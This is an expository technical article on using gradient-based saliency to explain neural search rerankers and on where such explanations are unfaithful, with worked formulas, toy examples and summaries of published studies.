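# Gradient-based saliency for explaining neural rerankers, and where it is unfaithful

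## Neural rerankers and faithful explanation

Gradient-based saliency methods are used to explain a neural network's output. They take derivatives of the output with respect to the input and turn them into one number per word, usually displayed as a heat map over the text. Researchers borrowed the idea from computer vision in the 2010s, tried it on text classifiers, and later applied it to rerankers in search. A reranker is a model that rescores and reorders the candidates returned by a first search that takes less compute. A saliency map for a reranker is meant to show which words of the query and the document drove the relevance score, which the system uses to sort documents. It is hard to tell whether the model relied on the highlighted words, because nobody has an independent record of how it arrived at its score.

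### Two-stage search

Almost every large search system now works in two stages, according to Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*. A fast method scans the whole collection and keeps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and a slower, more accurate model reorders only those. Running a typical neural reranker on the whole collection would take too much computation, because it needs a full pass through the network for every pair of query and document, and a collection can hold millions of documents.

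The classic first stage is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains, each shared word $w$ contributes a rarity weight $R_w$ times a frequency factor $F_w$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{w} R_w F_w,\qquad R_w=\log\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5},\qquad F_w=\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_w}{f_w+k_1 B},\qquad B=(1-b)+\frac{b\,\ell}{L}$$

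The sum runs over the words that occur in both texts. The logarithm gives rarer words more weight, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$. Among 8.8 million passages, a word found in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 9.1, and a word found in a million gets about 2.1. The factor $F_w$ grows with $f_w$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but it levels off. For a document of average length, with the search toolkit Pyserini's default settings of $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, $F_w$ is 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten, and it never exceeds 1.9. The term $B$ compares the document's length $\ell$ with the average length $L$, which keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

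BM25 needs no separate explanation method because its score is a sum with one term for each word the query and document share, which shows how much each word contributed. However, it matches words without regard to meaning, so the phrase "star-crossed lovers" adds nothing to a text's score for the query "tragic love story". A neural reranker can connect the two phrases, but its score is not a sum of separate contributions from each word.

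### Inside a BERT cross-encoder

The design that most explanation research has studied comes from Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-Ranking with BERT*. BERT is a transformer network from Google, pretrained on the task of guessing hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Nogueira and Cho took the top 1,000 BM25 candidates for each query and had BERT score them one at a time. Their model, later named monoBERT, is a cross-encoder, meaning that it reads query and document together as one token sequence:

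CLS · query · SEP · document · SEP

CLS and SEP are artificial tokens. CLS opens the sequence, and SEP marks the end of each text. The query can have up to 64 tokens and the whole sequence up to 512. Text beyond either limit is truncated.

Tokens are often smaller than words. BERT's tokenizer splits "biking" into "bi" and "king", and "adversarial" into four pieces, none of which means anything by itself. An explanation method that assigns numbers to tokens has to join these fragments back into words before a person can read the result.

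The network next replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two standard BERT models. It adds a second vector that marks the token as part of the query or the document, and a third that encodes its position. The sums pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector using all the others. The network compares the token's vector with every other vector, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "chair" contains information from the whole input, including the query.

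The reranker computes its score from only the final vector at the CLS position. The last layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix to produce two numbers, called logits, one for "relevant" and one for "non-relevant", and a softmax function converts them into a probability. The choice of which of these quantities to explain affects the explanation. A document word can affect the ranking only through the attention layers that feed into this vector, so the score cannot simply be divided among the words at the last layer.

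Training also does not determine how the network judges relevance. Nogueira and Cho fine-tuned the network on query-passage pairs labeled relevant or not relevant. These labels do not indicate which words make a passage relevant, so the network may learn any pattern that predicts them.

On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with about one known relevant passage per query, the larger BERT model raised MRR@10 from 0.167 to 0.365. MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the first ten results contain none. TREC Deep Learning, an evaluation series on the same kind of passages, has far fewer queries (43 in 2019 and 54 in 2020) but many judged passages for each. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports that monoBERT raised nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries from 0.506 to 0.738. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher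 when the most relevant documents are ranked highest among the first ten. Researchers also often use BEIR, a group of retrieval datasets from different domains, and Robust04, which has 250 queries over 528,000 news documents.

### Other rerankers, and the ones now in use

A bi-encoder encodes the query and the document separately and compares the two vectors, typically with a dot product. Bi-encoders are fast enough for the first stage of retrieval because the system can compute all document vectors in advance, but the network never processes query words and document words together.

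Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, kept the joint input but changed the output. Their model, monoT5, receives the text "Query: … Document: … Relevant:" and is trained to continue it with "true" or "false". A softmax over the two words' logits gives the probability used for ranking. Many rerankers built on large language models work in a similar way. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant recipe as fine-tuning an open-weight language model to score one query-document pair at a time. Other designs compare two candidates or a whole list at once. Some recent list-based rerankers write out a chain of reasoning first, and others take their scores directly from the model's attention weights, as Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) report in *RE³RANK*.

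In late November 2026, *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) compared nine dedicated rerankers with "decision models", a class of networks introduced that September which answer yes/no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no text. The dedicated rerankers ranged from a small MiniLM cross-encoder with 22.7 million parameters to models with more than 8 billion, such as Qwen3 Reranker 8B. Two commercial rerankers (Voyage Rerank 3 and Cohere Rerank 4 Pro) and one decision model (Perplexity Decider v1.2) tied for first, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.540 across six families of test sets.

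Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. Five of the nine dedicated rerankers in Gruber's overview are commercial services that return only scores, so outsiders cannot apply gradient-based explanation to them. The other four have published weights, as does the 26-billion-parameter Perplexity model. Gradients are computed the same way for these models as for BERT, but there is less evidence about how saliency performs on them. Most direct tests of saliency on rerankers concern the BERT family, and a result about a 12-layer cross-encoder may not hold for a network many times its size.

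### What a gradient is, and why it is taken at the embeddings

A gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes slightly.

Suppose a toy reranker scores a single word whose embedding has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the score is $s = a^2 + 3b$. For the embedding $(2, 1)$, the score is 7. The slope is $2a = 4$ in the direction of $a$ and 3 in the direction of $b$, so the gradient is $(4, 3)$. If $a$ rises by 0.01, the gradient predicts that the score rises by 0.04, which is close to the true rise of 0.0401. If $a$ is instead set to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of $4 \times 2 = 8$, but the score falls from 7 to 3, which is only half the predicted amount.

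For small $\Delta x$, $S(x + \Delta x) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x) \cdot \Delta x$. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) brought this approximation to text, using the size of the derivative to measure how sensitive the decision is to each dimension of a word's embedding. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that a slope near zero means the score is insensitive to that input, but this is true only for small changes. In BM25, for example, the eleventh occurrence of a word adds about 0.01 to a term-frequency factor of 1.74. The curve is nearly flat there, yet the word may account for most of the score. People who look at a saliency map usually want to know how much a word contributed, but a raw gradient measures the effect of a small change.

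The nudge has to be applied to a token's embedding, because the token itself is an entry in a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 items, and no small step leads from "yoga" to "pilates". The embedding is a vector of numbers that can change by any amount, so the derivative exists there. As *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, the result is a separate slope for every dimension of the embedding, and a person cannot interpret a single dimension. Some rule has to pool the 768 slopes of a BERT token into one number, and different rules can give different heat maps. A second, less discussed problem is that almost every point near an embedding corresponds to no word, so the gradient describes how the reranker would respond to inputs that no user could type.

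Gradient-based saliency takes little compute. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes it as one backward pass through the network, as in training, but starting from the prediction instead of the training loss. The result ranks words by how sensitive the score is to small changes in their vectors. Deleting the words of a 200-word passage one at a time and rescoring after each deletion would take 200 forward passes.

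### When a heat map looks right

Such a method assigns each token a number called an attribution, and the attributions for all the tokens of one input form a saliency map. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Papers on the subject had often conflated the two.

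A heat map can look convincing without explaining a ranking. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu et al., 2022) gives a ranking for the query "can you do yoga from a chair", in which the top result is a page titled "10 Yoga Poses You Can Do in a Chair". The top five documents all contain both "yoga" and "chair", and their scores range from 9.37 to 9.29. A buying guide for yoga ball chairs comes fourth, ahead of a page on chair yoga for seniors that plainly answers the question. The presence of the two words alone cannot account for that order, even though a heat map that highlighted them in the top title would satisfy nearly everyone.

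Suppose a reranker had learned from its training data that pages with a numeral in the title tend to be relevant, and it gave the first page most of its score because of the "10". Deleting the numeral would sharply lower the page's score, while deleting "yoga" would hardly change it. The heat map on "yoga" and "chair" would still look sensible, but it would misrepresent why the page scored well. This reranker is hypothetical, but Anand and colleagues consider it a real danger that large pretrained rankers can learn shortcuts and produce correct rankings for the wrong reasons.

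A heat map that highlights words matching the query is often correct. Qiao and colleagues, as summarised by Anand and colleagues, removed words from documents and measured how a BERT-based ranker's scores changed. The score depended on only a few tokens per document, many of which matched the query exactly or were close to it in meaning. Such a map is therefore equally plausible for a ranker that relies on matching words and one that counts numerals, and closer inspection of the map will not show which ranker produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. If people could already tell how the model reached its decision, they would not need the explanation.

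An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and make better decisions, even though none of the maps showed how the model works.

A third quality is stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the settings change in ways that should not matter. Jacovi and Goldberg connect it to faithfulness through the common assumption in the literature that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. On that assumption, two very different saliency maps for nearly identical documents with nearly identical scores cannot both be faithful. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, however, since a method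 that always highlighted the first word of the document would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. These proxies can disagree across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts validation as an open problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that most definitions of faithfulness remain informal and proposes a stricter one, which requires that attributions predict the effects of interventions on the input within a stated tolerance, and that the model has been trained for those kinds of intervention. The second condition is a problem for rerankers because a passage with "yoga" removed is unlike the passages in a relevance training set, so a drop in score might reflect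 either the missing word or the unusual input.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would pass such tests without exception, because an explanation simplifies the model and must be inaccurate somewhere. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful.

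## Choosing the score or score difference to explain

Every gradient method differentiates a single number, which someone has to choose before computing attributions. This choice is awkward for a reranker because its scores matter only relative to each other. A document that scores 5.5 comes first if its rivals score 4.5 and last if they score 6. Most published saliency maps nevertheless explain the score of a single document. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) cites two earlier gradient-based studies of rankers, both of which explained one document's relevance score for one query.

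*Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (Singh and Anand, 2018) treats "why is this document relevant?" and "why does this document rank above that one?" as separate questions. People who ask about a ranking probably mean the second more often. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) cites Miller's survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative.

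### Why the rank itself will not do

The obvious number to explain is the document's rank, which is one plus the number of documents with a higher score:

$$\text{rank}(d)=1+\sum_{k\neq d}\mathbf{1}[s_k>s_d]$$

A tiny change to a word's embedding changes the scores only slightly. Unless two documents are exactly tied, their order stays the same, so the gradient of the rank is zero for every word. At an exact tie, the rank jumps and the gradient does not exist.

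Measures computed from the order, such as nDCG@10 and Kendall's tau (which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one), have the same problem. In *Rank-LIME*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) needed a differentiable measure to fit a simple linear model to a ranker's behaviour, so they tried four smooth substitutes. With otherwise identical settings, the agreement between their explanations and a BERT ranker's order ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 depending on the substitute. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (2020) replaces rank differences with differences in relevance score, which is also the simplest option for gradients.

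### Logit, probability and log-odds

Many rerankers turn a logit $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Sorting by $s$ or by $p$ gives the same ranking, because the sigmoid always rises. The gradients differ, however. By the chain rule, for the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. It is the same for every token of the input, so it shrinks all the plain gradients by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A heat map scaled to its own largest value would look the same with or without it. The factor matters when comparing maps of different documents. At a logit of 2 it is about 0.105, so the same logit gradient gives a probability gradient about 43 times as large as at a logit of 6.

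Integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, is more sensitive to the choice because the factor changes along the path. Points where the probability is near 0.5 count for far more than points where it is near 1. Suppose the logit is 0 at the baseline, "shingles" alone raises it to 2.5 over the first part of the path, and "vaccine" alone raises it to 6 over the rest. Applied to the logit, IG gives the words 2.5 and 3.5, or 42% and 58% of the total. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9241 and then to 0.9975, so IG on the probability gives them 0.4241 and 0.0734, or 85% and 15%, which reverses their ranking.

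Whether to explain the probability or the logit depends on the question. Probabilities suit the question of why a document passed a cut-off of 0.5. They are poorly suited to comparing documents that already score high, because logits of 6 and 7 become probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9991.

MonoBERT and monoT5 instead apply a softmax to two logits, which equals a sigmoid of their difference. For monoT5's "true" and "false", therefore,

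$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}}$$

The log-odds is the proper counterpart of a single logit. Explaining $z_{\text{true}}$ alone would be a mistake because that logit ranks documents very poorly. When Nogueira and colleagues sorted documents by it, the retrieval metrics were close to zero.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, even if $t$ depends on the input, but changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of $t$. Two networks can therefore give identical softmax outputs near an input and have very different saliency maps for a single logit. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), altering an image classifier in this way left its outputs and the heat maps of its probabilities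 unchanged but strongly distorted the heat maps of its logits.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to explain probabilities, particularly with IG, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the output is close to 0 or 1. Experimental evidence partly contradicts this preference. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tested attribution methods on images, reports that plain gradient methods gave markedly different results for logits and probabilities, and that explaining logits located the important regions better. Such differences are expected with many classes, because the gradient of one softmax probability also depends on the gradients of all the other logits.

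For a reranker that answers "true" or "false", there is little reason to explain any score other than the log-odds. It does not change when the same amount is added to both logits, and it does not flatten out at high scores. The same holds for larger language models that score one document at a time from a pair of answer words.

### The margin between two documents

Single-document maps have a related problem, whether they explain the logit or the probability. If a reranker adds an amount $t(q)$, which depends only on the query, to every document's score, the ranking stays the same but the attributions of the query words change in every map.

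Training may well leave such a term in place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists three ways to train a cross-encoder. Pointwise training computes a loss for each document separately, which constrains its absolute score. Pairwise training uses the margin between a relevant and a non-relevant document, and listwise training uses a softmax over all the candidates' scores. The pairwise and listwise losses don't change when every score for a query rises by the same amount, so they don't fix $t(q)$.

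The term disappears from the margin, $m=s(q,A)-s(q,B)$. For the query "shingles vaccine schedule" and two documents, A and B, suppose both baselines score 0, all other tokens have zero attribution, and the attributions sum to the score, as they do in IG.

| Query word | Document A | Document B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| vaccine | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| schedule | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
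| Total | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Both single-document maps rank "shingles" first and "schedule" last, but the whole margin between A and B comes from "schedule". Someone who looked only at A's map would conclude that A won because of "shingles", which raised B's score just as much. Even a perfectly accurate map of A's score would not explain why A outranked B.

Subtraction is simple for these query words. The query comes first in both inputs, so each query token has the same embedding and position in both, and its gradient for the margin is its gradient for A's score minus its gradient for B's. Document words are harder to compare. In a cross-encoder, A's words don't affect B's score, so their gradients for the margin are the same as in A's own map. B's words keep their gradients with the sign reversed. Explaining the difference between the scores therefore requires matching words across the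 two documents before subtracting, which is easy if both contain "schedule" but much harder if one of them says "two doses, two to six months apart".

The order of operations also matters. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, define contrastive gradients for a language model's choice of one next word over another, and they subtract the two outputs before doing anything else:

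$$g^*(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big)$$

The contrastive gradient $g^*$ is the gradient of $q(y_t) - q(y_f)$ with respect to $x_i$, the embedding of an input token. Here $y_t$ is the word the model chose, $y_f$ is the alternative, and $q$ is the model's output for each. The token's saliency is either $g^*$ multiplied by the embedding or the L1 norm of $g^*$. Subtracting two separate saliency maps gives the same result as computing one map from the difference if we multiply by the embedding, but not if we take the norm. For example, if a query word's gradient is $(1,0)$ for document A's score and $(0,1)$ for document B's, both have a norm of 1, so subtracting the maps gives the word a saliency of 0. But the gradient of the margin is $(1,-1)$, which has a norm of 2.

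For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", an ordinary map usually credits the choice of "barking" mostly to the preceding word, "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. When Yin and Neubig contrasted "barking" with "crying", the weight moved to "dog". When they contrasted it with "walking", the weight moved to "stop". They also tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on 12 sets of sentence pairs, with the sentences in each pair differing in one point of grammar. Overall, contrastive maps agreed better with the words that decide the grammar than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always beat random numbers. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since it assumes that the models use the same words a grammarian would.

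Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to failures of newer language models on ordinary benchmarks. They used a modified form of gradient × input and found it informative for some failures but not all. One obstacle was that they could find a suitable alternative word in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In a reranker, the other documents in the list already serve as the alternatives.

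Small margins are a more serious obstacle, because the pairs people want explained are often neighbours in the ranking. Tan and colleagues kept only logit differences above 1, partly because a change of number format alone can shift logits by up to about 0.5. The top five pages in the chair-yoga ranking described earlier had scores only 0.08 apart. The scales may not be comparable, but a margin that small is likely to leave little to explain beyond noise. Subtracting attributions can also add their errors together. If each attribution of 3.0 for "shingles" is off by 0.3, the difference could be off by 0.6. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) reports the same pattern for explanations based on simple retrieval rules. On both Robust04 and MS MARCO, these did poorly for pairs of documents with close scores and much better for pairs with scores far apart.

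The rival also has to stay the same throughout. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), a study of language models, fixes both tokens of a contrast before changing anything in the model, so that a switch of rival cannot cause a jump in the result. For a reranker, this means choosing a specific document as B. If B is defined as whichever document ranks second, deleting a word can move a different document into second place, and the margin will then change for a reason that has little to do with the word.

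### A paired formula for neurons

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, built the comparison into the attribution method. They used neuron integrated gradients, a version of IG that assigns importance to units inside the network instead of input words. For a neuron $y$, their formula is

$$\text{NIG}^y(x_+,x_-)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\sigma\big(z(x'_++t(x_+-x'_+))-z(x'_-+t(x_--x'_-))\big)}{\partial\gamma_y(t)}\;\frac{\partial\gamma_y(t)}{\partial t}\,dt$$

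The input $x_+$ is the query with a relevant passage, and $x_-$ is the same query with a non-relevant one. Their baselines are $x'_+$ and $x'_-$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, both inputs move together from their baselines to the full text. The function $z$ gives the logit, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\gamma_y(t)$ is the neuron's activation at point $t$. The first fraction measures how strongly the sigmoid of the margin responds to this activation, and the second measures how fast the activation changes.

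In an earlier paper, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues treated relevant and non-relevant passages separately. In the new paper, Vast and colleagues paired them to study how a cross-encoder distinguishes the two, not only how it scores each. Pairing also gave them one set of important neurons per dataset instead of two. They relate the formula to InfoNCE, a loss used to train models to score relevant passages above non-relevant ones.

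The sigmoid causes the reweighting described above, but based on the margin instead of the logit, so the parts of the path where the two passages score almost equally count most. If the baselines score equally, the attributions sum to $\sigma(m)-0.5$, which is 0.38 for a margin of 2 and just under 0.5 for a margin of 10. A very easy pair therefore cannot dominate an average over many pairs, which is useful for finding neurons that matter in general. The plain difference is easier to read when explaining a single margin to a person.

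The formula would also work for words, with token embeddings in place of neurons. But pairing a relevant passage with a non-relevant one only shows how the model separates good results from bad, not why it ranked one good result above another.

### Explaining a whole result list

Summing or averaging the maps of all the documents in a list produces a single picture, but it can hide the words that determined their order. In the shingles example, the average is 3.0 for "shingles", 2.0 for "vaccine" and 0 for "schedule". Only "schedule" decided the order, but its two attributions have opposite signs and cancel. An average shows what the top documents have in common, which may be worth knowing, but their order depends on how they differ.

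The Rank-LIME experiments give some idea of the loss. For 50 MS MARCO queries, Chowdhury and colleagues turned each explanation into word weights, re-sorted the documents using only those weights, and compared the result with the ranker's own order. For a BERT ranker, Kendall's tau was 0.39 with weights averaged over single-document explanations, 0.42 with weights combined from explanations of document pairs, and 0.47 with weights fitted to the whole list. For a T5 ranker, the figures were 0.32, 0.41 and 0.48. Random weights scored below 0.2 for both rankers. The methods ranked as one would expect, though for BERT the gain from averages to pairs was small. All these explanations came from perturbing the text, not from gradients.

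Summing the margins of all pairs hides something as well. In a list of $n$ documents, the one at rank $i$ is above $n-i$ others and below $i-1$, so

$$\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n+1-2i)\,s_i$$

For five documents, the weights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The third document contributes nothing, and the result is mostly a contrast between the top and the bottom of the list.

The choice of pairs affects the result even when nothing cancels. Singh and Anand explained a ranking by searching for terms with which a simpler ranker would reproduce its pairwise preferences. They argue that using only pairs from the top results brings general words into the explanation that merely occur alongside the important ones. Adding pairs from further down the list counteracts this, but adding too many makes the explanation fit the tail better than the top.

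A softmax over the list avoids some of these difficulties when the question is why one document came first. The gradient of the log-probability of document $d$ is

$$\nabla\log P_d=\nabla s_d-\sum_k P_k\,\nabla s_k$$

This is the document's own gradient minus a weighted average of the gradients over the list, with the most weight on the highest-scoring competing documents. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a closely related identity for image classifiers, where the map of a softmax probability is a weighted sum of differences between class maps.

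RankingSHAP uses no derivatives, so it can explain the order itself. It uses Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. It replaces the same features in every document with values from background data, ranks the documents again, and uses Kendall's tau to compare the new order with the old. Heuss and colleagues also suggest explaining only the top few results, or the position of one document.

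RankingSHAP was tested on an artificial ranker of job candidates that heavily penalises anyone who lacks the required qualifications. In one query every candidate was qualified, so qualification could not affect the order. Single-candidate Shapley values still gave it a high attribution, while RankingSHAP gave it one at or close to zero. This is the same problem as in the shingles example, but here the model's workings are known.

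On a real dataset with 136 numeric features, averaged single-document attributions misplaced the three most important features by about 24 positions, compared with 0.7 for RankingSHAP. The reference answer was a more computationally intensive estimate of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, so the gap shows how far apart the two targets are but does not establish which method is more faithful. Numeric features are also easier to replace across all documents than words in running text.

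Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use nDCG as the target instead and apply it to text rankers based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They dispute that RankingSHAP satisfies the axioms that define Shapley values. Shapley's theorem guarantees those axioms for any number the method divides up, so the disagreement seems to be largely about which number it should divide up. The two targets can also be more similar than they appear. When nobody has judged the documents, RankSHAP can take relevance from the ranker's own scores. The original order then has an nDCG of 1 by construction, and the target measures how much of that order is preserved.

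### Rerankers that read many documents at once

Listwise language-model rerankers take the query and up to about 20 passages in one prompt and write out an order. Each word of that output depends on the words before it, so there is no obvious score to differentiate. *FIRST* (Gangi Reddy, Doo and colleagues, 2024) provides one by labelling each passage with a single-token letter and ranking the passages by the letters' logits at the point where the model is about to write the first label. After training for this purpose, its 7-billion-parameter model averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.543 on BEIR, compared with 0.537 for RankZephyr, a similar model that writes out the full order. *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* (Chen, Pradeep and Lin, 2024) confirmed that using only these logits does not harm ranking on unfamiliar kinds of data.

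Each letter's logit has a gradient with respect to every token in the prompt, including the words of all the other passages. Attention mixes the passages together, so a word in passage F can raise or lower the score of passage C. Attributing part of C's score to that word can be correct, because the model scores C in the presence of F. The word may be highlighted because it made C look better or worse by comparison. Instruction words can also receive attributions, since words that tell the model to answer with a letter may raise the logits of all the letters, much as "from" raised every verb ending in "-ing". Taking the difference between two letters' logits removes whatever they share, and here it works for document words as well as query words.

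That difference exists only for passages in the same prompt. Gangi Reddy and colleagues rerank 100 candidates with a window of 20 that moves up the list 10 places at a time. Two passages that never share a window have no such difference, and a passage that moves from the bottom of the list to the top gets a new score in each window.

The order of the passages also matters. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that shuffling the input lowered the FIRST model's average nDCG@10 on BEIR from 0.516 to 0.498. In a separate test with one relevant passage, the model did worse when that passage appeared late in the prompt. A word-level map cannot show the influence of position separately, because position is not a word, so that influence gets mixed into the words' attributions.

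Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that grade several passages in one prompt. They compared five trained models whose nDCG@10 differed by no more than 0.010. After a reshuffle, the sets of passages above a fixed threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model. They write the scores for input $x$ in order $\pi$ as

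$$f(x,\pi)=\mu(x)+\delta(x,\pi)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all orders and $\delta$ is what this particular order adds. A gradient splits in the same way, so a map made from one prompt partly explains the arrangement of the passages. Averaging the maps over many shuffles, with each word tracked to its new position, would estimate the gradient of $\mu$. This costs one backward pass per shuffle, and the result describes an average score that the search system never used if it ran the prompt only once. To explain the ranking a user actually saw, the map has to come from the original order. The averaged map is better suited to asking what the model generally responds to in those passages.

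A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that applies gradient attribution to listwise language-model rerankers, so it is unknown how faithful any of these maps would be. The nearest work is on ordinary text generation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that explains the logit of the next word by combining gradients with attention. The method could technically be applied to the letter that identifies a passage, but the reranking prompt would contain 20 competing passages.

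## Computing word attributions from gradients

To attribute a score to words, a program tokenizes the query and the document, looks up an embedding $e_i$ for each token, and runs the reranker to get the score $S$. It then backpropagates from $S$ to the embeddings to get a gradient $g_i=\partial S/\partial e_i$ for each token. It reduces each gradient to a single attribution $A_i$ with a pooling rule, then combines the attributions of word fragments into one per word. To explain the margin between two documents, the program backpropagates from the difference between their scores.

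The methods below differ mainly in the pooling rule and in the points at which they take the gradient.

### Methods that need one backward pass

The simplest rules measure the size of the gradient:

$$A_i^{L1}=\sum_d |g_{i,d}|,\qquad A_i^{L2}=\sqrt{\sum_d g_{i,d}^2}$$

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the token's embedding moves a short distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every dimension can move by the same small amount. Neither norm can be negative, so neither shows whether a word raises or lowers the score.

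Gradient × input does keep a sign:

$$A_i^{G\times I}=e_i\cdot g_i=\sum_d e_{i,d}\,g_{i,d}$$

Gradient × input estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant. The method therefore has an implicit baseline of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). The estimate is exact only if the score is linear. For the earlier example $s=a^2+3b$ at $(2,1)$, the gradient is $(4,3)$ and gradient × input is 11, but setting both inputs to zero would lower the score by only 7, from 7 to 0.

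Thresholds cause a different error. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs 0 for inputs up to 10 and the input minus 10 above that. Just above the threshold, the output is almost 0, but gradient × input assigns about 10 to the input and −10 to the unit's bias, a constant learned in training. A heat map over words omits the −10 because the bias doesn't belong to any word.

### Two mentions of the same word

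BM25 levels off as a word recurs, and a neural reranker can learn to do the same. An extreme version makes the consequences easy to see. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how strongly a document mentions the query term in two places, and let the score be

$$z=4\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

One full mention earns all four points, so a second adds nothing. At $(1,1)$ the score is 4, but both gradients are 0 because a slight change to either mention leaves the sum above 1. The gradient norm and gradient × input are therefore also 0, and the heat map is blank even though these two mentions are the only evidence in the document. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this shape to criticise gradients.

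Deleting one mention also changes nothing, since the other still earns the full score. Deleting both costs 4.

Saturation and redundancy are separate effects, and both are present here. Saturation means that the score is flat at the actual input, so the slope there gives no information about how the score reached its value. Redundancy means that either mention can stand in for the other. A document with a single, very strong mention, $(2,0)$, has saturation without redundancy. The gradient is still 0, but deleting the mention lowers the score by 4.

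Shrikumar and colleagues count both zeros at $(1,1)$ as failures, which seems too harsh for the deletion result. Zero is a bad answer only to someone who wants to know where the four points came from. If an editor asks whether cutting one of the two mentions would hurt the page's ranking, zero correctly implies that it would not.

The gradient norm can also be large for a mention that contributes nothing to the score. At $(0.5,0)$ the score is 2 and both slopes are 4, even though the second mention is absent. Gradient × input assigns 2 to the first mention and 0 to the second.

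### Averaging over noise or along a path

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S(e+\epsilon_k)}{\partial e_i},\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The program then pools $\bar g_i$ as before. The whole method takes $n$ forward and backward passes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original score averaged over the noise. Some implementations average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

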